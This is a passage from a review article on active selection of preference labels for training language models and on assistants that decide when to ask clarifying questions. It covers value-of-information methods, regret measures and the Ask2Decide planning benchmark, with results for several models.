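| InfoMax (bandit, reduces uncertainty) | 2 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
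| DRTS (large gap) | 2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (large gap) | 2 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (large model against small one) | 0 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The two bandit methods that minimise regret did worse than random selection on both measures. The two large-gap rules that use a judge did better than random selection on both, and 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs trained a better language model than 60,000 random ones. One benchmark of chat quality accounts for much of the gain. The order is the same without it, with average gains of 0.083 for DRTS, 0.036 for random selection and 0.019 for Double Thompson Sampling.

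The bandit methods found good answers. But when a model learns to prefer an answer that scores 4.9 to one that scores 4.6, it moves away from a good answer and doesn't learn to recognize a bad one. The label is also less reliable when the rewards are close. If they differ by 0.1, an annotator picks the better answer only 52 percent of the time.

The model learned a lot from obvious pairs, even though people could easily have predicted their labels, because it had not yet been trained on those labels. DPO starts with the trained model identical to the reference model, so the logarithm in its formula is zero for every answer. DPO therefore initially gives each answer in a pair a 50 percent chance of being preferred, even when one is clearly better.

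DeltaQwen takes this approach to its limit by pairing answers from a large and a small model in the same family and assuming that the large model's answer is better, so it needs no labels. It still produced the largest gain in the language model. Much of the benefit of a large gap must therefore come from the pair itself and not from information the judge provides about preferences. However, DeltaQwen's pairs were a poor basis for a reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the pairs' lack of variety.

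The disadvantage of the bandit methods also depends on how developers train the model. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random selection and Double Thompson Sampling both did very well on large datasets. The large-gap rules were still among the best and needed far fewer pairs.

### When random selection is just as good

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO, where the model in training writes all the candidate answers. The active rule first picks the prompts on which the model's answers are least predictable. For those prompts, it then picks the pairs of answers with the largest difference in reward, as measured by the model's own probabilities. Active and random selection received the same number of labels, again from AI judges.

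The active rule did not consistently beat random selection. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it did about as well with one judge and worse with two others. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection cut its average accuracy on general benchmarks by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, because accuracy fell sharply in some runs. With active selection, the average changed by less than half a point. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for the stronger models.

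This rule and those of Melikidze and colleagues both favour large gaps, but their results differ, most likely because they drew on different sets of answers. A single model's answers to one prompt are often similar in quality, while a pool of 30 models includes some very weak ones. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest models, their results became much worse. A pool of the five largest and five smallest did nearly as well as all 30.

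How each rule measures the gap may also matter. Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model already trained on other data. Oh and colleagues used the DPO formula, which gives a gap of zero for every pair at the start of training, so their rule can't rank the pairs until training has changed the model.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They also show that a high win rate can be misleading. With the weakest judge, some trained models beat their original versions in over 90 percent of comparisons while losing more than 10 points on general benchmarks.

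### A guarantee that adapts to the problem

Zhao and Jun want a reward model that orders every pair correctly. Their simpler algorithm asks about the pair with the highest value of

margin of error − size of the estimated difference.

For the two average answers in the table of four pairs, this is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. For the excellent and the useless answer, it is 0.5 − 6.5 = −6, so the algorithm does not select that pair for labeling.

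Suppose there are 100 pairs, and labels for one pair give no information about the others. The true difference is 1 for 99 of the pairs and 0.1 for the last. A method designed to reduce uncertainty equally across all pairs keeps collecting labels for every pair until the order of the closest one is clear. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes 100/0.1² = 10,000 labels. Zhao and Jun's method stops collecting labels for a pair once its order is clear, so it needs about 100 + 1/0.1² = 200.

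They also give a more elaborate algorithm with a general guarantee. The number of labels it needs depends on how close the pairs in the actual problem are, while earlier guarantees covered only the hardest case. If no difference in reward is extreme, the main term in that number is within a constant factor of the fewest labels that any reliable method could use. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

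On Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, the simpler algorithm predicted held-out choices more accurately than five rivals, including random selection. Zhao and Jun then used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. When scored by two larger reward models, the simpler algorithm's picks did better on average than every rival's, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

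The large-gap results are compatible with this finding. Zhao and Jun kept the language model fixed and trained only the final layer of a reward model, so a label was useful mainly as information about preferences. In DPO, a pair also shows the model what to write and what to avoid. The evidence on reward models is less consistent. Large gaps worked well for Melikidze and colleagues, who did not test D-optimality, but worked less well than D-optimality for Shen and colleagues.

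### Labels from a crowd

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared active with random selection in simulated control tasks, such as walking, solving mazes and twirling a pen with a robot hand. They chose 60 comparisons by information gain, using five methods to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Active selection clearly beat random selection with three of the methods when the labels were simulated, but with none when the labels came from a crowd of real annotators. All the reward models predicted the crowd's labels poorly.

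Zhou and Biyik's methods assume a single set of preferences, but they think the crowd annotators probably wanted different things. If half of the annotators prefer speed and half prefer caution, a question about speed versus caution will always look uncertain, so an active method may keep asking it without settling the answer. Zhao and Jun's gains with human labels show that active selection can work with real annotators, but their task and reward model were very different.

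### Whom to ask

Some methods choose the annotator as well as the pair. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability β, so that

chance of picking the better answer = σ(β × difference in reward).

If two answers differ in reward by 1, an annotator with reliability β = 0.5 picks the better one 62 percent of the time, and an annotator with β = 3 picks it 95 percent of the time. The more reliable annotator's label then carries about seven times as much information about the reward. Reliability can also vary by subject, so a system might send medical prompts to a doctor and programming prompts to an engineer.

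But an annotator may have a low β because their values are unusual, not because they are careless. A system that stops asking such people will get more consistent labels by ignoring a minority. Selecting annotators for reliability can't settle whose preferences the model should learn. Liu and colleagues argue that developers have to decide this first, choosing, for example, an average, the preferences of a particular group or those of each user.

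### The regret these methods minimise

The bandit methods minimise bandit regret, which counts every weak answer shown along the way, rather than the regret of the final decision, which here is the model that the developers end up with. Their poor results are therefore not evidence against choosing questions by decision regret. Bandit regret makes sense if the answers go to users who rely on them. In a labelling project, the only harm from a bad answer is the time spent reading it, and that answer may be especially useful for training the model.

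The other rules don't measure the regret of the final decision either. D-optimality and information gain choose pairs to make the reward model more accurate, and large-gap rules choose pairs that make clear training examples. Zhao and Jun count the pairs ranked in the wrong order, regardless of how large a loss each mistake causes. In their example with 100 pairs, about half of the 200 labels go to the near-tie, where choosing the wrong answer loses only 0.1. If a loss of 0.1 were acceptable, the system would not need to ask about that pair.

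The results of these methods, good or bad, are therefore not evidence about regret-based elicitation. Zhou and Biyik's results do give a reason to measure the final decision. Their reward models differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences, but the control policies trained on them performed about equally well. Similarly, in the robot studies, better estimates of a user's weights didn't lead to better driving.

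### Every model that training could produce

Regret-based elicitation compares the recommended option with every alternative. For a language model, the options are all the policies it could learn, and each policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to every prompt. If an answer has 100 tokens (short pieces of text) and the vocabulary contains 50,000, a single prompt has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers. Regan and Boutilier needed nearly a day to list the policies that could be best for a problem with only 64 states.

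A formula gives the best rival under any one reward function. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. But the rescaling requires a sum over all possible answers, so developers can only approximate the rival through training. The system would also have to search every plausible reward function for the worst case. Scoring one candidate pair would require doing all this for both possible labels, and there may be millions of pairs.

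The problem is much smaller if the model writes a few answers and a reward model picks one, because the only possible decisions are then those answers, as with plans A, B and C in the first example. Zhao and Jun discuss a measure close to decision regret called the suboptimality gap, which is the largest loss on any prompt from picking the wrong answer. Earlier researchers proved upper bounds on this gap that shrink with the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels halve the bound.

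Zhao and Jun object that the suboptimality gap depends only on the worst prompt and ignores the order of the answers below the best one. The second objection matters when the reward model will be used to train a language model, because it then has to score many mediocre answers as well. If the reward model only has to pick the best of eight answers, labels that settle the order of the other seven are wasted.

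Zhao and Jun tested a rival method by Das and colleagues that has a guarantee about the suboptimality gap, and it did worse at picking the best of eight. However, that method chooses the pair with the widest uncertainty rather than the pair whose label would most reduce the possible loss. None of these studies ran a fair test, which would choose labels by that reduction and compare the answers picked with those picked after the same number of random labels.

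## Assistants that weigh the value of a question against its cost

Someone who tells an assistant to "book a flight to London" has said nothing about price, times or stopovers. An assistant built on a language model can guess these details or ask about them. Developers who collect preference labels can put their questions to paid annotators, but an assistant interrupts the person it is supposed to be helping. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore had their assistant ask only when it expected the answer to improve its decision by more than the interruption cost. It works like this:

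1. The language model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It works out how good each available action would be under each possibility, and finds the action with the best average.
3. It drafts several questions. For each one, it predicts the possible answers, revises the probabilities after each answer, and finds the best action again.
4. The assistant subtracts the cost of asking from each question's value of information.
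5. If the best question still has a positive value, the assistant asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

### A flight on an uncertain date

Suppose a traveller says on a Wednesday that they want to fly "next Friday". The assistant is 85 percent sure they mean Friday of the following week, but they might mean the day after tomorrow. The right booking is worth 100 units to them, and answering a question costs them 3. The loss from a wrong date depends on the ticket:

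| Ticket | Loss if the date is wrong | Value of booking now | Value after asking | Gain minus cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free changes | 10 | 98.5 | 100 | −1.5 | Book |
| Change fee | 60 | 91 | 100 | 6 | Ask |
| No changes | 300 | 55 | 100 | 42 | Ask |

The assistant should ask whenever a wrong date would mean a loss of more than 20 units, because a 15 percent chance of that loss outweighs the 3 units lost by asking. The answer provides 0.61 bits of information about the date whichever ticket is on sale, so a rule based only on information gain or confidence would treat all three cases alike.

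The value of a question also depends on the other available actions. If the traveller could pay 25 units extra to add free changes to the unchangeable ticket, the assistant could book that option, with an expected value of 73.5 units. The question would then be worth 26.5 units instead of 45, before subtracting its cost.

### Tests in four domains

Dong and colleagues tested their assistant on guessing which of 100 animals a player has in mind, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, choosing among three flights, and shopping online from a vague request. They compared it with assistants that never asked questions, asked a fixed number, decided for themselves when to stop, or stopped once their confidence passed a threshold, but not with any that chose questions by information gain.

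In the flight task, the assistant was given five of a user's earlier choices and had to predict the next one. With GPT-4.1, it earned a reward of 0.36 after an average of 1.5 questions, while the assistant that asked a fixed number of questions needed four to do as well. In online shopping, the new method did only about as well as the best confidence threshold, but it required no threshold tuning.

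The researchers combined the animal and disease games to test whether the assistant would adjust to the stakes. Identifying the animal correctly earned 1 point, and a correct diagnosis earned 10. In one pair of games, the assistant stopped asking about the animal well before a rival with a 90 percent confidence threshold. In the medical game, it kept asking questions after the rival had stopped at a wrong diagnosis, and it found the right one.

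The largest reported gain, 1.36 points, comes from these combined games with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Based on the published figures, each score appears to be the total from ten animal games and one diagnosis, which would make the maximum 20.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | 0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | 1.36 |
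| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

The method's lead grew as the cost of asking rose to 0.05, but at higher costs the method fell behind. The rivals in this table had the advantage of a setting tuned separately for each cost. Even so, the gain of 1.36 is not typical, as the lead over the best rival was only 0.26 in the paper's main results for the same model, games and cost.

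### Acting first and letting the user correct

When a user can easily correct a mistake, an assistant can learn what the user wants by acting and seeing whether they correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REVOIR that accounts for this by comparing the value of asking first with the value of acting now and perhaps receiving a correction.

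In the flight example, the assistant could show the traveller a draft booking before paying. If correcting a wrong date costs the traveller 4 units, a 15 percent chance of a wrong date gives an expected cost of 0.6 units, compared with 3 for asking first. The assistant should therefore prepare the draft without asking, even for the unchangeable ticket.

REVOIR keeps a list of five possible intentions, written in ordinary language. The language model scores how well each fits the conversation so far, and the system turns these scores into weights. It then drafts five questions and simulates one answer to each question for every intention.

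One test used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed less clarification in total, counting corrections. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, every other method needed more total clarification than REVOIR. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when given more reasoning effort, and their answers did not consistently improve, so extra reasoning did not replace weighing a question's value against its cost.

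In the other test, a simulated household robot had to cook while respecting preferences the user had not mentioned, such as using non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained specifically to ask in this setting, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. In that comparison, REVOIR used examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied 49.5 percent, about as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

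### Assistants that choose by information gain

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent that handles retail orders and airline bookings. During training, the model earned a reward if the user's answer raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal, and zero if it stayed silent. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the model could have earned the reward with a vague question.

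The trained model raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6 to 27.3 percent. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps overall. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate. In a separate test, the success rate rose and then levelled off or fell as the researchers allowed more questions, probably because irrelevant exchanges distracted the agent.

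Information gain may work well here because the "goal" consists mostly of details the agent needs for the task, so learning more about it usually helps the decision too. *CLAIM* (2026) similarly targets the decision by choosing the question that most reduces uncertainty about the final answer.

In *GUIDE*, Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) measured the regret of the final recommendation but did not use regret to choose questions. Their system recommends one of 75 investment portfolios and asks the questions that most reduce its uncertainty about how the investor would rank all 75. Some of that uncertainty, such as the order of the 40th and 41st portfolios, doesn't affect the recommendation.

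With five simulated investors, GUIDE's average regret fell from 0.278 after one question to 0.038 after five. Two earlier systems started at 0.678 and 0.651. Much of GUIDE's early lead came from survey data on real investors and a procedure for finding out which features matter to the user. A version that had both but asked only for comparisons of two portfolios started at 0.279.

For two of the investors, GUIDE's regret fluctuated after its early low point, while the comparison-only version kept improving and finished with lower regret. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that some late questions looked informative but shifted an estimate that was already good. In normal use, GUIDE would stop asking questions once its ranking had settled. The study didn't compare GUIDE with a method that used value of information, so it can't show whether such a method would have avoided the problem.

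### Where the two criteria met

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that scored questions by information gain but was otherwise identical. They ran both versions on the ambiguous questions with Llama-3.1-8B, at seven limits on how many words a user would read and write without penalty. An assistant that answered immediately scored 0.495 for correctness, and one that already had the right answer scored 0.619.

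| Can the user correct the answer? | Criterion | Questions and corrections | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Value of information | 1.9 to 5.6 | 0.537 to 0.553 |
| No | Information gain | 2.0 to 9.1 | 0.523 to 0.540 |
| Yes | Value of information | 2.2 to 4.1 | 0.562 to 0.569 |
| Yes | Information gain | 3.6 to 10.2 | 0.556 to 0.577 |

Value of information gave better answers than information gain at all seven limits when the first answer was final, and at five of the seven when users could correct it. The differences in correctness were small, at most 0.028. The main benefit was that it asked fewer questions, especially when the limits were generous, because the information-gain version kept asking after its answers had stopped improving. The household test did not include an information-gain version.

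*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the other direct comparison, made while training an assistant. The method starts several copies of a conversation from the same point. The assistant asks a particular question in some copies and carries on as normal in the others. The difference in average results shows how much the question helped this assistant, and a separate program learns to predict that difference. The assistant performed better in all six settings when the researchers chose its practice questions using these predictions than when they used information gain. In two settings, choosing by information gain was worse than giving no guidance.

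A looser comparison in the same paper gave more mixed results. It included one method that estimated the value of information without special training and another that was trained to ask questions using the reward from Deng's team. The untrained method did better in six of ten settings and worse in four, so measuring the right quantity is not enough if the assistant measures it badly. The full CLEAT method, which learns from measured results, came first in all ten settings.

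### What an interruption costs

Dong's assistant charges the same for every question, although some questions are much more of a nuisance than others. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a cost with three parts:

cost of a question = 1 + reading effort + avoidability.

The last two range from 0 to 1. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look the answer up. A clear and necessary question might score 1.3, and a confusing one about something the user has already said might score 2.4. A language model gives the ratings. When human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions and saw a difference in effort, they agreed with this measure 75 percent of the time.

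In customer-service tasks, limiting agents to one to three questions cut the total cost by 36 to 73 percent and kept 86 to 94 percent of the reward. A rule adapted from Dong's method had a cost of 30.7 on a 100-point scale, slightly higher than the 29.5 for agents that could ask freely, and earned slightly less reward. However, the adapted rule compared information about the user's needs with a threshold, so this was not a full test of value of information. Adding a check of each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the cost by 13 percent compared with the limit alone.

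Whether a question is worth asking also depends on the other tasks under way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. If an agent searches for a missing fact itself, the person remains free to help with the other tasks. But if the agent asks, it can do other work while it waits for a reply, which can be a reason to ask immediately. Timing matters too. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research in which people took time to recover from badly timed interruptions.

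### When people choose to ask

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's decisions to ask questions follow expected regret. In the first experiment, 125 people imagined situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. Participants could answer by listing every drink, listing only one type, or asking what the customer wanted. The experiment varied the number of drinks and how predictable the customer's taste was.

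In the researchers' model, a perfectly suited answer is worth 1, the wrong type of drink is worth 0, and a full list is worth 1 minus the effort of giving it. The chance of asking rises with the expected regret of the best answer available:

chance of asking = σ(3.6 × (expected regret − 0.18)),

where σ is the S-shaped function from the preference-label models. The researchers estimated both numbers from participants' choices. Using their average estimates for effort and uncertainty as well gives roughly these results:

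| Drinks on offer | Customer's taste | Best answer without asking | Expected regret | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Predictable | Full list | 0.11 | 44% |
| Few | Unpredictable | Full list | 0.11 | 44% |
| Many | Predictable | The likely type | 0.17 | 49% |
| Many | Unpredictable | Full list | 0.32 | 62% |

Participants followed this pattern. Uncertainty made them ask more when the list was long, but had no clear effect when it was short, because they could name everything. The model fitted their choices better than versions that ignored either effort or uncertainty. The researchers did not compare it with a model based on information gain.

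In the second experiment, 118 people rated how likely they would be to act or ask after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" With two possible cabinets instead of one, ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100. A third cabinet made no further difference, although it raises the chance of opening the wrong one from a half to two thirds. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4.5 points.

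These results only partly support expected regret. People responded to both uncertainty and stakes, but in the second experiment they asked almost as soon as there was any doubt. Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this by proposing a threshold above which more regret makes little difference. They fitted their model only to the first experiment and did not vary the cost of asking. Participants also read about imaginary situations, so asking took no time and bothered no one.

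### Estimates that the model makes itself

A value-of-information assistant needs accurate probabilities to decide well when to ask. If it assigns a probability of 99.5 percent to the traveller's date when the probability should be 85 percent, it calculates an expected loss of 1.5 units from booking the unchangeable ticket and books without asking, although the true expected loss is 45. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where mistakes are more serious.

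Judging by their cost table, Dong's assistant probably made the opposite error and overrated its questions. At a cost of 0.20 per question, it did worse than an assistant that never asks. An assistant with accurate estimates can't do worse than that on average, because it asks only when it expects a net gain.

REVOIR's list of five possible intentions may also omit what the user wants, and the system may then rate the question that would reveal the omission as not worth asking. REVOIR also has to estimate how good its answer would be under each intention, and a language model that writes a poor answer may also rate it too highly. Like other myopic methods, these assistants can miss questions that are useful only when asked together.

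Every test of these assistants used simulated users, whose replies may differ from those of real people. This problem also matters for Ask2Decide. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read finished conversations and judge whether the assistant's last answer would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of 18 cases when the simulated user was dissatisfied. A simulated user that is dissatisfied too often makes clarification look more necessary than it is.

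REVOIR still gave better final answers than the information-gain version when simulated users brushed off a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." These users never gave misleading replies, so the test doesn't show how REVOIR would perform if they did.

### What averaging gives up

None of these assistants guards against the worst case. Suppose the assistant knows there is only a 0.5 percent chance that the traveller means the earlier Friday. The unchangeable ticket has an expected loss of 1.5 units, less than the 3-unit penalty for asking a question, so the assistant books it. In 1,000 such bookings, about five travellers lose 300 units each, or 1,500 in total. Asking all 1,000 travellers would have added up to 3,000 units in penalties. Minimising the average loss therefore gives a lower total loss, but it doesn't limit how much any one traveller can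 lose.

An assistant that used max regret would ask every time, because the booking could lose the traveller 300 units, however unlikely that is. A traveller who answered correctly would then lose at most the 3 units for the question, even if the assistant's probabilities were badly wrong.

It is hard to decide which intentions count as possible. A rental program can work with fixed ranges for each value, but a language model can always generate another meaning, such as that the traveller wants London in Ontario or would prefer a train. If every such possibility counts, the assistant will never stop asking, but the guarantee won't cover any unlikely ones the designer excludes. Averaging avoids this problem by giving far-fetched meanings very little weight. A designer could combine the two approaches by averaging for most decisions but requiring confirmation before any nonrefundable purchase,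 much as the household robot needs permission before it moves the vase.

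## Ask2Decide, a test of whether AI agents ask about facts that change the plan

A language model may misjudge how much a question is worth, and in most conversations nobody can calculate the right figure. For some planning problems, a solver (software that finds the best plan under a set of rules) can calculate it by working out what each missing fact would change. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 such problems released in November 2026. The tasks include scheduling drivers, assigning nurses and blending candy. The agent starts each task without some of the facts, and the solver calculates the minimax regret of leaving each one unknown.

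The agent receives a short request and the organisation's records. The overseer, called the operator here, also has notes about today that are not in the records. For example, a truck may have broken down, a customer may have placed a new order, or a rule may be so familiar that nobody wrote it down. The agent can ask questions and run a solver before it submits a plan. It knows that its first plan counts, but it may revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejects it.

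The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about specific objects. If it also answered general questions, the agent could ask "any other constraints?" and get every note at once. This restriction makes the choice of questions matter, but a real dispatcher would probably give a useful answer to the general question.

### The regret of not knowing a fact

The benchmark scores a plan by its loss, which runs from 0 to 1. A plan that breaks any of the day's rules is unworkable and has a loss of 1. For any other plan,

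loss = (cost of the plan − lowest possible cost) / lowest possible cost, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the agent knows a set S of the hidden facts and is unsure about one more, h. The regret of not knowing h is

Δ(h, S) is the minimum, over all plans x, of the larger of x's loss if h is false and its loss if h is true.

This is minimax regret with only two possibilities in the feasible set. The regret is zero if the same plan is best in both cases. Any hidden fact outside S keeps the value it has in the records, or stays absent if the records don't mention it.

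The formula is simpler if h only rules out plans. A plan that h rules out has a loss of 1 if h is true, so the safest choice is usually the best plan that h allows. The regret is then that plan's extra cost as a fraction of the lowest cost without h.

Price changes need the full formula. In the candy task, the best possible profit today is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if glucose syrup were still at its recorded price, but the best blend is the same at both prices. The higher price reduces profit whether or not the agent asks about it, so not knowing it has zero regret. The price of maltose does change the best blend, and not knowing it has a regret of 0.093.

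### A fact that matters only in combination

In the ride-scheduling task, two vehicles take passengers from door to door, and the agent has to minimise the distance. The records say vehicle 1 must be back by 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. They also omit a rule that no ride may last more than 25 minutes. Tang and colleagues calculated the regret of each fact twice, once for an agent that knows only the records and once for an agent that knows all the other hidden facts:

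| Fact | Regret if the agent knows only the records | Regret if it knows all the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| No ride may exceed 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |

A simplified version with made-up routes shows how this can happen. Suppose only four plans are possible, and a third hidden fact is that the bridge is closed.

| Plan | Distance | Vehicle 1 back at | Longest ride | Uses the bridge |
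|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 km | 11:30 | 20 minutes | Yes |
| 2 | 135 km | 9:50 | 35 minutes | No |
| 3 | 153 km | 11:00 | 22 minutes | No |
| 4 | 154 km | 9:55 | 24 minutes | No |

An agent that has only the records picks plan 1. The early return would force it to switch to plan 2, which is 35 percent longer, so the regret is 0.35. The ride limit has zero regret at this point, because plan 1 stays within it.

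An agent that knows about the ride limit and the bridge has already ruled out plans 1 and 2. The early return only moves it from plan 3 to plan 4, which is 1 km longer, so its regret is 0.007. But an agent that knows about the early return and the bridge picks plan 2, whose 35-minute ride breaks the limit. Switching to plan 4 adds 19 km to plan 2's 135 km, so the ride limit has a regret of 0.141.

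If the agent ranked its questions only once, at the start, it would put the ride limit last. If it recalculated the ranking after each answer, it would ask about the early return first and then find that the ride limit had become important. Recalculating doesn't help when no fact is useful on its own, as in the workshop booking.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, call facts complements if they are worth more together, and substitutes if each is worth less once the others are known. For example, temperature and dew point are each weak predictors of rain on their own, but rain is likely when the two are close. Chen and Waggoner prove that if all the facts are substitutes, an efficient algorithm can find a set worth at least 63 percent of the best allowed set. If the facts are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best value without checking an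 exponential number of combinations. Their proof concerns expected value instead of worst-case regret, but the ride-scheduling task has the same difficulty, because one of its facts loses value as the agent learns more and another gains value.

Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by using only missing facts that don't depend on one another, as Scale Labs does in its test of when agents ask for help. This makes scoring easier but leaves out a common situation in planning, where one new rule makes another matter.

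### Twins

Ask2Decide also includes "twins", which are facts that sound important but don't change the plan. A twin has the same form as a relevant fact but concerns a different object, and its regret is zero. In the ride-scheduling task, the twin of vehicle 1's early return is a note that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. If vehicle 2 is back by 10:30 in all four of the made-up plans, the note doesn't affect any of them.

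The tasks contain 235 hidden facts, of which 131 are relevant and 95 are twins. An agent that asks about everything should learn both kinds at the same rate, while one that works out what could change its plan should learn relevant facts at a higher rate. The closest earlier benchmark, OR-Clarify, has no such comparison. Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, built it from 100 incomplete planning requests. They labelled how serious each missing requirement was but did not calculate how much worse the plan would be without it.

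### How four models did

Tang and colleagues tested four language models on all 43 tasks. They also gave each model every hidden fact at the start, to separate poor questions from poor planning.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss with all facts given | Loss of first plan when asking | Unworkable first plans | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
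| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but its average loss rose to 0.60 when it had to ask for them. Nearly all of this loss came from the 58 percent of first plans that were unworkable.

The scoring partly explains why learning half the relevant facts helped so little. A plan that brings a vehicle back one minute late has the same loss as a plan that ignores every rule. A typical task has three relevant facts. If an agent has an independent 52 percent chance of learning each one, it learns all three only 14 percent of the time.

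The three models that regularly asked questions learned relevant facts 5 to 11 percentage points more often than twins. The difference was 5 to 12 points when we count only facts they had specifically asked about. This preference disappeared on the 17 large tasks with exact regret labels, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37 percent of the relevant facts and 39 percent of the twins.

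However, even a perfect questioner would ask about some twins. The solver has the 10:40 deadline for vehicle 2's return, but the agent doesn't. As far as the agent can tell, the deadline could be 10:00, which would rule out all four plans, so it may have good reason to ask. The solver also checked each twin only against the records alone and against the full set of other facts, so a twin could still matter to an agent that has only some of those facts. The difference between relevant facts and twins therefore shows how well the models' questions match the facts that turned out to matter, a harder task than asking sensible questions.

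The models recovered some of the loss after the operator rejected a plan. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after revisions. The other three models finished between 0.42 and 0.45, although their first plans had ranged from 0.60 to 0.82. An agent learns from a rejection that it has missed something, so the final plan is a poor measure of how well it asked. Waiting for a rejection is also risky if nobody checks the plan before using it.

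Each model attempted each task only once in each condition, so chance may account for some of the differences. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95 percent interval is 42 to 63 percent for relevant facts and 30 to 53 percent for twins. GPT-6.1 Sol was also not OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as nearly as good as GPT-6 Astra at professional work, at a fifth of the price. A stronger model might ask better questions, but GPT-6.1 Sol plans well and its loss still rose by a large amount, which suggests that planning ability alone isn't enough.

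### How people answered

To find out how real operators reply, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. They compared the people's 321 replies with those of a default simulated operator, a language model that had the notes and a single set of instructions.

In 43 percent of their replies to wrong plans, people left out the fact that would have corrected the plan, often saying only that it was wrong. The default simulator left out the fact in 7 percent of its replies. People also wrote shorter replies, averaging 24 characters compared with the simulator's 35.

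Although the default simulator was easier for the agent in some respects, the agent's first plan was unworkable in 48.5 percent of sessions with the simulator, compared with 32.9 percent of sessions with people. After revisions, the figures fell to 6.1 percent with the simulator and 7.6 percent with people. The agent therefore usually found a workable plan even when people didn't explain what was wrong, at least on these smaller tasks.

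Larger studies of customer-service agents also found that simulated users behave differently from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulators gave more details at the start and complained less than people did. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 percent.

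Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users both understated and overstated their agent's success with people. On tasks that the agent never completed with a simulated user, it succeeded 31 percent of the time with people in the United States. On tasks it completed in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39 percent of the time with people. With only five runs per task, chance may explain part of the difference. Switching the language model that played the user also changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

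### A simulator based on the human sessions

Telling a simulator to act more like a person may not work. When Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their own findings, some behaviours became more realistic, but the simulator's overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Tang and colleagues instead built a simulator called CalOp, which takes some of the decisions away from the language model:

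1. A program draws a type of reaction at random, such as accepting a plan or rejecting it without a reason, using rates from the human sessions. It also sets the length of the reply and the maximum number of facts.
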